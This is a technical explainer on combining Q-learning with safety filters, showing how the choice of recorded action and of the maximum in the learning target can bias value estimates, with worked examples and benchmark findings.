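# Safety filters in Q-learning: how they bias value estimates and how to keep the estimates correct

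## What are Q-learning and safety filters?

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the immediate and future reward the action will bring. A safety filter is separate software between the agent and the machine it controls. It lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. Engineers combine the two because an untrained agent explores largely at random, and random actions can damage a physical machine or its surroundings.

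In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), a randomly initialised agent learned to steer a small physical car while a supervisor checked each steering angle and replaced unsafe ones with safe ones. At first, the agent rarely chose a safe angle. After roughly 400 steps, its rewards had clearly improved and the supervisor intervened less. By the end of training, the agent rarely proposed an unsafe angle.

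So early in training, the car mostly executed steering angles that the agent had not proposed. Anyone designing a learning rule for such data must decide whether the proposed or the executed action gets credit for the outcome, and which actions count as available in the next state. If either choice is wrong, the Q-values can converge to the wrong numbers, and more training will not fix them.

### Values and the update rule

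The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow time $t$:

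$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q^*(s',b)$$

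An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act well without a model of the world by picking the action with the highest value in its current state (the "greedy" action). The maximum is over the actions available in $s'$, and a safety filter changes which actions are available.

The agent does not know $P$ or $r$, so it cannot solve the equation directly. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed a rule that approaches the solution from experience alone. The agent keeps a table with one number for each state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it changes a single entry:

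$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The term $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$ is the learning target, a new estimate of the action's value. The full bracket is the gap between the target and the old entry, and the step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap the update closes. Suppose the old entry is 5, the reward is 1, the largest entry in the next state is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then 10, and a step size of 0.1 moves the entry from 5 to 5.5.

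Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under four conditions. Rewards must be bounded. The environment must be stationary, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same distribution of outcomes. The step sizes for each state-action pair must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do when $\alpha = 1/(n+1)$ on the $n$-th visit. The infinite sum lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the random error shrink to zero. Finally, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, which is the most demanding condition.

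Their proof uses an imaginary deck of cards, each recording the state, action, reward and next state of one experience. To take an action in this card game, a player searches down from the top for a card with the right state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to its step size, then receives the recorded reward and moves to the recorded next state. The Q-learning table holds exactly the optimal values of the card game, and the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows. The argument assumes that each card records the action that produced its outcome, so crediting the wrong action biases the values.

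*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) proves the same result differently. If two tables differ by at most $D$ in any entry, their maxima in any state also differ by at most $D$, so applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once to each gives tables that differ by at most $\gamma D$. Repeated application therefore brings all tables towards a single one, $Q^*$, and the step-size conditions control the noise that comes from sampling one next state at a time. This proof is more general, since rewards need only finite variance and the choice of which action to try next may depend on past experience, as it does in any practical system.

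Both proofs also allow the available actions to differ from state to state. Tsitsiklis builds this into the model, while Watkins and Dayan mention it in a footnote and say that the extension is straightforward. Both theorems apply only when the Q-values are stored in a table, so they don't cover neural networks. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

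### Learning from actions the agent would not prefer

The four conditions don't require the agent to choose good actions while it learns. It could pick actions at random, and the table would still converge to the values of the best policy. Researchers call such a method off-policy. It works because the reward and next state used in the target depend only on $s$ and $a$, not on why the agent chose $a$. The maximum over next actions then estimates the value of acting greedily from the next state, whether or not the agent does so.

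SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) is closely related to Q-learning but has no maximum in its target. The target is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. SARSA is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory mistakes. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that SARSA reaches $Q^*$ only under the extra condition that the agent keeps trying every action while its choices become greedy in the limit. It is enough for the agent to choose at random with probability $c/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, with $c$ between 0 and 1, and greedily otherwise.

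The difference can change which action looks best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, left and right, where going right leads towards a state in which one of the actions carries a penalty. Under greedy behaviour, right is worth 75.8 and left 74.9. If the agent explores half of the time, it sometimes takes the penalised action, and left becomes the better choice, at 58.8 against 58.6 for right. Both pairs of values are correct for the behaviour used to compute them. A Q-value is defined only once we specify the behaviour that follows the action, so with a filter we must also specify whether that behaviour is filtered.

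### Safe now and safe later

A car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The agent chooses a braking rate every half second. If it coasts for one step, the car travels 5 metres without hitting anything. But the car is then 7 metres from the wall and still needs 10 metres to stop, so no later action can prevent the crash.

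Coasting broke no rule when the agent chose it. An action can be safe now and still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) separates the constraints that define whether the system is safe now from those that ensure it can still be kept safe at every later instant. A filter has to enforce the second set.

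The concept that makes this precise is controlled invariance. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy can keep the system inside it forever. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, take the largest such set that contains no failure state, write it $\Omega^*$, and define the safe action set in a state $s$ as

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a \in A : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^* \,\}$$

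"Possible" here means any outcome the transition probabilities allow, however unlikely. For the car, $\Omega^*$ contains every combination of distance and speed for which the stopping distance is at most the distance left. With 12 metres left and a speed of 10 metres per second, the safe action set contains all braking rates from about 2.85 up to the maximum of 5.

Smaller invariant sets exist too. The states in which the car stands still form one, and a filter built on it would be safe but would never let the car move. It therefore matters how much a filter forbids beyond what safety requires, not only whether it is safe. Real filters usually forbid somewhat too much. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the actions that are safe from those that a given method can verify as safe. The verified actions are a subset of the safe ones,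 so the method may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. If the system starts in a state with a verified action, taking it leads to a state that also has one, so by induction the system stays safe.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 published methods by what they do about unsafe actions, and found three approaches.

With masking, the software works out the set of safe actions before the agent chooses, and the agent picks only from that set. This is easy with a handful of discrete actions, because the software can check each one, remove the unsafe ones, and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Continuous actions are harder, because the software needs the whole safe set in a usable form before the agent acts. Krasowski and colleagues propose mapping the full range of actions linearly into the safe range, but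 their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. The braking example doesn't meet this requirement, because the full range from 0 to 5 is centred on 2.5 and the safe range is centred near 3.9.

With replacement, the agent can propose any action, and the filter then checks it. The filter passes a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with an action that may be unrelated to it. The substitute may be a random draw from the safe set or the output of a fallback controller, which for the car could be full braking. A fallback controller has the advantage of working even when there is no time to compute the whole safe set, because the filter only has to check the proposed action and, if it is unsafe, apply the fallback.

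Projection also acts after the proposal but stays as close to it as it can. Given a proposal $a$ in state $s$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

and executes the solution. If the agent proposes a braking rate of 1, the car brakes at 2.85. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume that the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, since otherwise the closest safe action may not be unique. A car with an obstacle dead ahead may be able to swerve left or right with equal safety, and a proposal to go straight is equally far from both. In discrete action spaces there may be no sensible distance at all. And being close to the proposal is no guarantee of a high reward, so projection can pick a worse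 action than the best safe one, as Gros and colleagues showed.

The choice of intervention also determines which actions the agent gets data about. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent gets more data there and less from the interior. A fallback controller also concentrates the data, but on the fallback action. Random replacement spreads the data evenly over the safe set, which helps exploration but hinders exploitation. Masking just limits the agent's own exploration to safe actions.

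### Where the safe sets come from

All of these methods need a set of safe actions, or at least a test for whether an action is in that set, and control engineers have several ways to get one.

Reachability analysis computes which states the system can be driven into or kept out of. In its most complete form, it finds the largest safe set by solving an equation much like Bellman's, with safety in place of reward. Oh and colleagues put the limit for exact numerical solution at about six continuous state variables. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but without the formal guarantee.

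A control barrier function is a function of the state that is positive inside a known safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast the function may fall, so the system slows down as it nears the edge. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, projection becomes a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, especially when there are moving obstacles.

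Before each step, a filter based on predictive control searches for a sequence of actions that starts from the current state, respects the constraints, and ends in a small region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the search fails, the filter continues with the last plan that worked. A simpler variant tests only one plan, the agent's proposed action followed by a backup controller, and accepts the proposal if the simulated system ends in a safe state, such as a standstill for a car. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that use a backup controller in this way by their filter-inactive sets, the regions where each filter does not change the agent's actions.

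Formal synthesis comes from computer science. The engineer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the valve never opens while the pump is running". An algorithm then combines the requirement with a finite model of the environment to work out which actions are allowed. Researchers usually call the resulting filter a shield. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of states, which limits the method to small discrete problems.

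### Hard filters and limits on expected cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses no filter at all. It works with the constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises its expected return while its expected total cost stays below a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

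Here $c$ is the cost of being in a dangerous state. The budget limits the average cost, so if a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred is acceptable (ignoring discounting). The agent may also exceed the budget during training, while it is still learning which states have a cost.

Oh and colleagues instead require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero, on each run and from the first step of training. They describe their problem as the limiting case of a constrained process with a budget of zero. Other methods fall between these two positions and guarantee safety with high probability, using a statistical model of which actions are dangerous.

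Cost budgets have the large advantage of needing no model of the system. The agent learns from experience what is dangerous, which is tolerable in a simulator or wherever mistakes do little harm. A hard filter needs a model in advance, and it guarantees safety only for behaviour that the model covers. Even then, engineers often settle for less than absolute safety. In autonomous driving, for instance, the specification may exclude collisions that other road users cause and that the car could not have avoided.

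An agent under a cost budget occasionally hits the wall, and its table then holds a value based on that experience. A hard filter stops the agent from ever taking an unsafe action, so the condition that the agent try each action infinitely often in each state fails for every unsafe action.

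## Where does a filter bias the value estimates?

Whether the missing data on unsafe actions bias the Q-values depends on which values we want to estimate. There are three reasonable candidates, and a small example helps distinguish them.

In state A, the agent can go right, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or left, which gives 0 and leads to state B. In B, it can go fast for a reward of 10 or slow for a reward of 1, and both end the episode. Going fast is unsafe, but the reward doesn't include a penalty for accidents. The filter replaces fast with slow. The discount factor is 0.9.

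### Three sets of correct values

The unfiltered values $Q^*$ solve the Bellman optimality equation of the problem without the filter. Fast is worth 10, so left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than right. These values are correct for an agent that can take any action.

The safe values describe the best policy that uses only safe actions:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q_{\text{safe}}(s',b), \qquad a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

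Slow is worth 1, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 5, so the agent should go right. Fast has no safe value. In general, the state after an unsafe action may have no safe actions, which leaves the maximum over safe actions undefined.

The filtered values belong to a different decision problem, which Oh and colleagues call the filtered MDP. The filter counts as part of the environment. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$, the transition probabilities and rewards become

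$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

and the filtered values $Q_\phi$ solve the ordinary Bellman equation for this new problem. Every proposal has a filtered value, even an unsafe one. Proposing fast in B is worth 1, because the car (or whatever the agent controls) then goes slow. Left is again worth 0.9 and right 5.

The safe and filtered values agree here wherever both exist. They do so whenever the filter is perfect, which for Oh and colleagues means that it always returns an action from the largest possible safe action set and never changes an action that is already in that set. Each proposal then has the value of the action that the filter executes:

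$$Q_\phi(s,a) = Q_{\text{safe}}(s,\phi(s,a))$$

We can check this by substituting the right-hand side into the Bellman equation of the filtered MDP. The maximum over proposals $b$ in the next state becomes $\max_b Q_{\text{safe}}(s',\phi(s',b))$. Every $\phi(s',b)$ is safe, and every safe action is among them because the filter leaves it unchanged. So this equals the maximum over safe actions, and the equation holds. Markgraf and colleagues prove a similar result for projection: under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same whether one treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

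An estimate of 9 for left is therefore correct for the unfiltered problem but 8.1 too high for an agent that will always run with the filter. That agent needs the safe or the filtered values, so bias should be measured against those.

### Adding the filter after training

The simplest way to combine learning with a filter is to train without one, for example in a simulator, and switch the filter on at deployment. In the example, the agent learns that going left has a value of 9, so it goes left. The filter then replaces the fast action with the slow one, and the agent gets a discounted return of 0.9, when going right would have given it 5.

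*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this pattern as simple but warns that the policy may never internalise safety. The more specific problem in the example is that the agent goes to B because of an action the filter will block there. Picking the best safe action in B doesn't fix this, because the agent already made its mistake in A.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample of the same kind. An agent trained without the constraint heads for a path that returns 3 but passes through an unsafe state. A safety check added after training blocks that path only once the agent reaches the fork, where the remaining safe path returns 1. An agent trained with the constraint takes an earlier turn and gets 2. The paper uses this example to prove that filtering Q-values after training doesn't always give the best safe policy.

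### Which action to record, and which maximum to take

If the filter is on during training, the programmer chooses whether to record the action that the agent proposed or the one that the filter executed. The programmer also chooses whether the maximum in the learning target runs over all actions in the next state or only over the safe ones. The value estimates converge to a different limit under each of the four combinations.

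Suppose that the software records the executed action $u = \phi(s,a)$ and takes the maximum over all actions:

$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow Q(s,u) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{b \in A} Q(s',b) - Q(s,u) \,\right]$$

The environment never receives an unsafe action, so the table entry for an unsafe action never changes. It stays at its initial value, which we can call $c(s,b)$, but the maximum still includes it. If the agent keeps trying every safe action, the safe entries converge to the solution of

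$$Q(s,u) = r(s,u) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,u) \max\Big\{ \max_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',b),\ \max_{b \notin A_{\text{safe}}(s')} c(s',b) \Big\}$$

Tsitsiklis's contraction argument still works, because the frozen entries are the same in any two tables being compared. But the equation now describes a problem in which the agent can stop in any state that has an unsafe action and receive that action's initial value as a final reward, which the real environment doesn't give. If this reward is larger than the return the agent could get by acting safely from that state, the values of actions leading to it are too high.

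In the example, left converges to $0.9 \times \max(1, c)$, where $c$ is the initial value of fast. With $c = 0$, left gets the correct value of 0.9. With $c = 8$, it gets 7.2, while right correctly converges to 5. The agent then prefers left forever and receives 0.9 each time. Exploring more doesn't fix this, because the agent never gets to sample fast. If $c$ is between 1 and about 5.6, the estimate is still biased, but not enough to change the choice.

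The error is never negative, and it is at most $\gamma$ times the largest amount by which an unsafe action's initial value exceeds the value of the best safe action in the same state. With $c = 8$, this limit is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which equals the gap between 7.2 and 0.9.

An initial value of zero is harmless only if the safe values are not negative. Suppose the reward is −10 for going slow and −5 for going right. The true value of going left is −9, but a zero in the entry for fast raises the estimate for left to 0, so the agent goes left when it should go right. Some programmers also choose high initial values so that the agent tries each action until its value falls, but a filter blocks unsafe actions, so their values never fall. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes the same difficulty, that the Q-function gets no explicit signal about unsafe transitions if the agent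 never observes them.

The bias disappears if the software still records the executed action but takes the maximum only over the safe actions in the next state. The entry for fast may still be 8, but no target uses it, so left converges to 0.9. The standard convergence proofs allow each state to have its own set of actions, so the safe entries converge to the safe values. Gros and colleagues call for this restriction in the learning target. They also require it when the agent acts, because a Q-function that is correct only for safe actions may have its highest value at an unsafe one. They note that SARSA needs no change if the agent chooses all its actions from the safe set, since its targets then contain only safe actions. The restriction requires the filter to supply the safe actions in the next state. A filter that only tests one proposed action and falls back on a controller doesn't provide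 them directly.

Recording the proposed action and taking the maximum over all actions also works. The software is then running ordinary Q-learning in the filtered MDP, where proposing fast leads to going slow, so it is correct to credit the proposed action with the reward and next state that the executed action produces. If the filter always treats the same proposal in the same way, the standard convergence theorem applies. The agent can also try every proposal as often as it likes, so the condition that failed for unsafe actions holds again. The value of fast converges to 1 and the value of left to 0.9, whatever the initial values.

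The filter may even choose its replacement at random, as long as the probabilities in each state stay the same. Krasowski and colleagues show that the reward for an unsafe proposal then becomes the average over the possible replacements,

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \sum_{u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi_r(u \mid s)\, r(s,u)$$

where $\pi_r$ gives the probability of each replacement, and that the transition probabilities average in the same way. The value of the proposal is therefore an average of safe values and can't exceed the best of them. If B had another safe action worth 3 and the filter chose evenly between it and slow, proposing fast would be worth 2. The maximum would still be 3.

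Recording proposals means the agent needs some extra data, because projection can map several unsafe proposals to the same safe action. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In the braking example, proposed rates of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all become 2.85, so the agent must learn the same value separately for six table entries. If the table recorded executed actions instead, all of that experience would go into one entry.

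In the remaining combination, the software records proposals and takes the maximum over safe actions only. A perfect filter passes safe proposals unchanged, so their entries converge to the safe values. The entries for unsafe proposals converge to the filtered values, but no target uses them. The limit is the same as with the maximum over all proposals, but the initial values of unsafe entries can't distort the targets while the agent is still learning. However, whenever the filter replaces fast with slow, the sample updates only the entry for fast, which the targets don't use. An agent that seldom proposes slow itself will therefore take a long time to learn the value of slow.

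The table below gives the results for the example. The last two columns assume that every entry starts at 8 and that the filter is on when the agent acts.

| Recorded action | Maximum over | Value of fast | Value of left, starting at 0 | Value of left, starting at 8 | Return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no filter in training) | All actions | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Executed | All actions | Initial value | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
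| Executed | Safe actions | Initial value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Proposed | All actions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Proposed | Safe actions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 |

When discrete actions are masked, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so the filter can bias the estimates only through the maximum in the learning target. This happens if a programmer masks the agent's choice of action but forgets to mask the target. Krasowski and colleagues mask both in their description of a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

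### What researchers store in practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training on the executed action, because otherwise the value function assigns outcomes to actions the agent never took. This is good advice if the learning target also excludes unsafe actions. If the target still includes them, following the advice produces the only one of the four combinations whose value estimates can stay biased in tabular Q-learning.

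*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates Q-values. The software stores both the proposed and the executed action and trains the critic on the executed one. To compute the target, it draws the next action from the actor and passes it through the filter before the critic evaluates it. This target has no maximum over actions, but filtering the next action keeps unsafe actions out of it, as restricting the maximum to safe actions does in Q-learning.

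*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) estimates that the extra filtering would require solving 8,192 quadratic programs for each environment step. At 0.4 milliseconds each, this would add about 3 seconds per step and take up most of the training time. The paper instead uses implicit Q-learning, whose target doesn't sample a new action and so never calls the filter.

Older work mostly stored proposals. Of the 13 general replacement and projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues list with a known choice of stored action, eleven stored the proposal, six of them with a penalty for unsafe proposals, and two stored the executed action. The same survey reports that Gros and colleagues found no need to change Q-learning when it stores proposals. That agrees with the derivation above, but Gros and colleagues don't put it this way. They find that projection generally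 disrupts Q-learning and recommend maximising the Q-function over the safe set instead.

### When a lower return is not a bias

In this example, the best discounted return from A is 9 without a filter and 5 with one. The filter causes this loss of 4, and no learning rule can recover it. An agent that starts with a value of 8 for fast, records executed actions and takes the maximum over all actions gets only 0.9. Its biased estimate causes the further loss of 4.1, which a correct update would recover.

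A filter that forbids more than safety requires also causes a real loss of reward. If the filter also blocked right in A and replaced it with left, the agent could get no more than 0.9, even with correct Q-values. Its reward curve would look the same as that of the agent with the biased estimate, but changing the learning rule would not help.

We can tell the two cases apart by comparing an action's Q-value with the average discounted return that follows it. The agent should act greedily during this test, since exploration would lower the measured return. For the biased agent, going left has a Q-value of 7.2 but returns only 0.9, while for the agent with the overcautious filter both numbers are 0.9. Lim and colleagues list well-calibrated value estimates among their results, alongside safety and performance.

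### What the 2023 benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues (final version 2023) were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking experimentally. The two simulated tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. All filters used the same set of safe states. The five learning algorithms were DQN, the off-policy actor-critic methods TD3 and SAC, and discrete and continuous versions of PPO, an on-policy method. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds.

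All the filters prevented every safety violation, whereas unfiltered agents still had some after training converged. On the quadrotor, when the proposed actions were stored, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projecting an action to the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set. Small numerical errors also made some projections impossible to solve. These problems come from the filter itself and would lower the return even if all the Q-values were correct. Masking had a different limitation in continuous action spaces, where it required box-shaped safe sets.

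The benchmark also compared four ways of storing a transition:

- the proposed action with the reward that followed;
- the proposed action, with a penalty subtracted from the reward if it was unsafe;
- the executed action with the reward that followed;
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action, whenever the proposal was unsafe.

On the quadrotor, storing the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and beat the average of the unfiltered agents. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the executed action is less likely to be one the current policy would have chosen.

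In a table with a perfect filter, penalizing unsafe proposals can't bias the values of safe actions, because the best proposal in any state is a safe one, which incurs no penalty. With a penalty of 2, proposing fast in B is worth 1 − 2 = −1, but slow is still worth 1 and left is still worth 0.9. Without the penalty, fast and slow are both worth 1, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing fast. A constant penalty was enough in these two tasks, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that others may need more careful tuning.

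The results of learning from executed actions depend heavily on the algorithm, and two of the five algorithms in the average were versions of PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. In the pendulum tests of trained agents, continuous PPO with projection had a mean reward of −0.06 and no interventions if it had learned from proposals. If it had learned from executed actions, its mean reward was −1.14 and the filter changed 76% of its actions. DQN and TD3 scored −0.07 either way, with no interventions. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using penalised proposals wherever possible, and storing the executed action alone only if the method is off-policy.

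The benchmark compared rewards, interventions and safety violations, but not errors in the Q-values. It also didn't test different maxima while keeping the stored actions the same. It is therefore better evidence about PPO's need for data from its own policy than about the bias that gives the action "left" a value of 7.2.

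## Why is the nearest safe action not always the best safe action?

Even when an agent's Q-values are correct for every safe action, its filter can reduce its reward, because projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one regardless of its Q-value. Gros and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch of a Q-function whose peak lies outside the safe set.

### Two heaters

Two heaters warm a room, and the action $u = (u_1, u_2)$ sets their power in kilowatts. The Q-value is highest at (2, 0). Any other action is worth less, and the loss depends on its distance from the peak in each direction, $d = u - (2,0)$:

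$$\text{loss} = d^\top H d, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This expands to $d_1^2 + 1.6\,d_1 d_2 + d_2^2$, which equals $0.8\,(d_1+d_2)^2 + 0.2\,(d_1^2+d_2^2)$. The first term penalises errors in the total heat. The second term penalises moving each heater away from its preferred setting, and is much smaller for the same error.

The first heater's wiring is safe only up to 1 kilowatt, so the safe set contains every action with $u_1 \le 1$. The agent proposes (2, 0), and projection turns the first heater down to 1 kilowatt and leaves the second off. With $d = (-1, 0)$, the loss is 1.

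Turning the second heater on would be better. If it runs at power $y$, the loss is $1 - 1.6y + y^2$, which reaches its minimum of 0.36 at $y = 0.8$. Turning the first heater down further increases the loss, so (1, 0.8) is the best safe action. This action replaces most of the missing heat, even though it is about 1.28 from the proposal and the projected action is only 1 away.

The difference of 0.64 is the value lost to a single projection, assuming the agent acts optimally from then on. If every later step loses the same amount, the total loss with a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.64 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.4.

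The Q-values of the safe actions are correct, so the loss is not due to bias. It occurs because the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value among all actions, safe or unsafe, and the filter then replaces it with the nearest safe one. An agent that learns filtered values can avoid this loss, because proposing (1, 0.8), which the filter leaves unchanged, has a higher filtered value than proposing (2, 0).

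### Maximising over the safe set

The alternative that Gros and colleagues recommend, maximising over the safe set, rests on their Lemma 1. Converted from costs to rewards, the lemma assumes that the learned $Q$ equals $Q_{\text{safe}}$ for every safe action in every state that has one. The best safe policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(s) = \arg\max_{u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,u)$$

Suppose, for contradiction, that another safe policy $\tilde\pi$ earned a higher return than $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. In at least one state, $\tilde\pi$ would have to choose an action with a higher Q-value than the one $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ chooses. This is impossible, because $\tilde\pi$ also chooses only safe actions, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ already chooses the safe action with the highest Q-value.

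The proof takes for granted that such a state must exist, which we can check. If there were none, then in every state the best safe value $V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q_{\text{safe}}(s,u)$ would satisfy

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,\tilde\pi(s)) = r(s,\tilde\pi(s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{safe}}(s')\big]$$

Applying the same inequality to $s'$ and then to each later state turns the right-hand side into the full return of $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ could not have been better.

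The lemma holds even when the learned Q-values of unsafe actions are wrong. Such errors can make projection worse, because it starts from the action with the highest Q-value, whether or not that action is safe. Suppose that the Q-function is exact for all safe heater settings but has a false peak at (3, 3), where the agent has no data. Projection then gives (1, 3), with a loss of 5.2, while maximizing over the safe set still gives (1, 0.8).

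The next section covers the same restriction in the learning target. Gros and colleagues derive separate corrections for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of maximising a Q-function.

### When projection does find the best action

If the action with the highest Q-value overall is safe, the filter does not change it and no value is lost. The nearest safe action can also be the best safe action when the filter does change the action.

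The nearest safe action is also the best one when there is a single action dimension, the Q-function has one peak, and the safe set is an interval. If the peak lies below the interval, the Q-value falls all the way across it, so the lower endpoint is both the nearest and the best safe action. In the braking example, the safe rates run from 2.85 to 5. If an agent's Q-function rises to a peak at 1 and then falls, its best safe rate is 2.85.

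The nearest safe action can have a lower value than a safe action farther away. Suppose the best steering angle is 0, but an obstacle blocks every angle between −1 and 2. The value falls by 3 for each unit left of 0 and by 1 for each unit right of it. Projection changes the angle to −1, the nearest safe angle, which lowers the value by 3. Changing it to 2 would lower the value by only 2.

In several dimensions, projection is optimal if the safe set is convex and the Q-function is quadratic with equal curvature in every direction. The loss is then a constant times the squared distance from the peak, so the closest safe action also has the smallest loss.

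The nearest safe action can still be the best one when curvature is unequal. If the safe set is a box and $H$ has no off-diagonal entries, each component of the action has its own loss and its own limits, so projection finds the best safe action by clipping each component separately. The off-diagonal 0.8 causes the problem in the heater example because changing one heater's setting also changes the best setting for the other.

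### The cost of exact maximisation

With a short list of discrete actions, the agent can look up the value of each safe action and choose the highest. With continuous actions, it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Projecting an action onto a convex safe set is easy because the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Finding the safe action with the highest value can be harder because a neural network's value estimates can have many local peaks, and the safe set can be non-convex.

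*CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem exactly for networks of rectified linear units, each of which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. Finding the best action for such a network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *CAQL* gives each unit a binary variable that indicates whether its output is zero. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear in the action, and the remaining problem is a linear program. The networks in the paper had layers of 32 and 16 units, which allows $2^{48}$ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Solvers for mixed-integer programs can rule out most of them without checking each one.

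On five simulated robots, the exact method took a median of 71 to 263 milliseconds, depending on the robot. Times also varied a lot for the same robot. For a one-legged hopping robot, the median was 84 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 209. Gradient ascent, which adjusts the action in small steps to raise its estimated value, took about 0.1 milliseconds. The cross-entropy method, which samples many actions and narrows the search around the best ones, took 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds. Neither guarantees the best action, but a robot that has to act ten times per second may not be able to wait for the exact answer.

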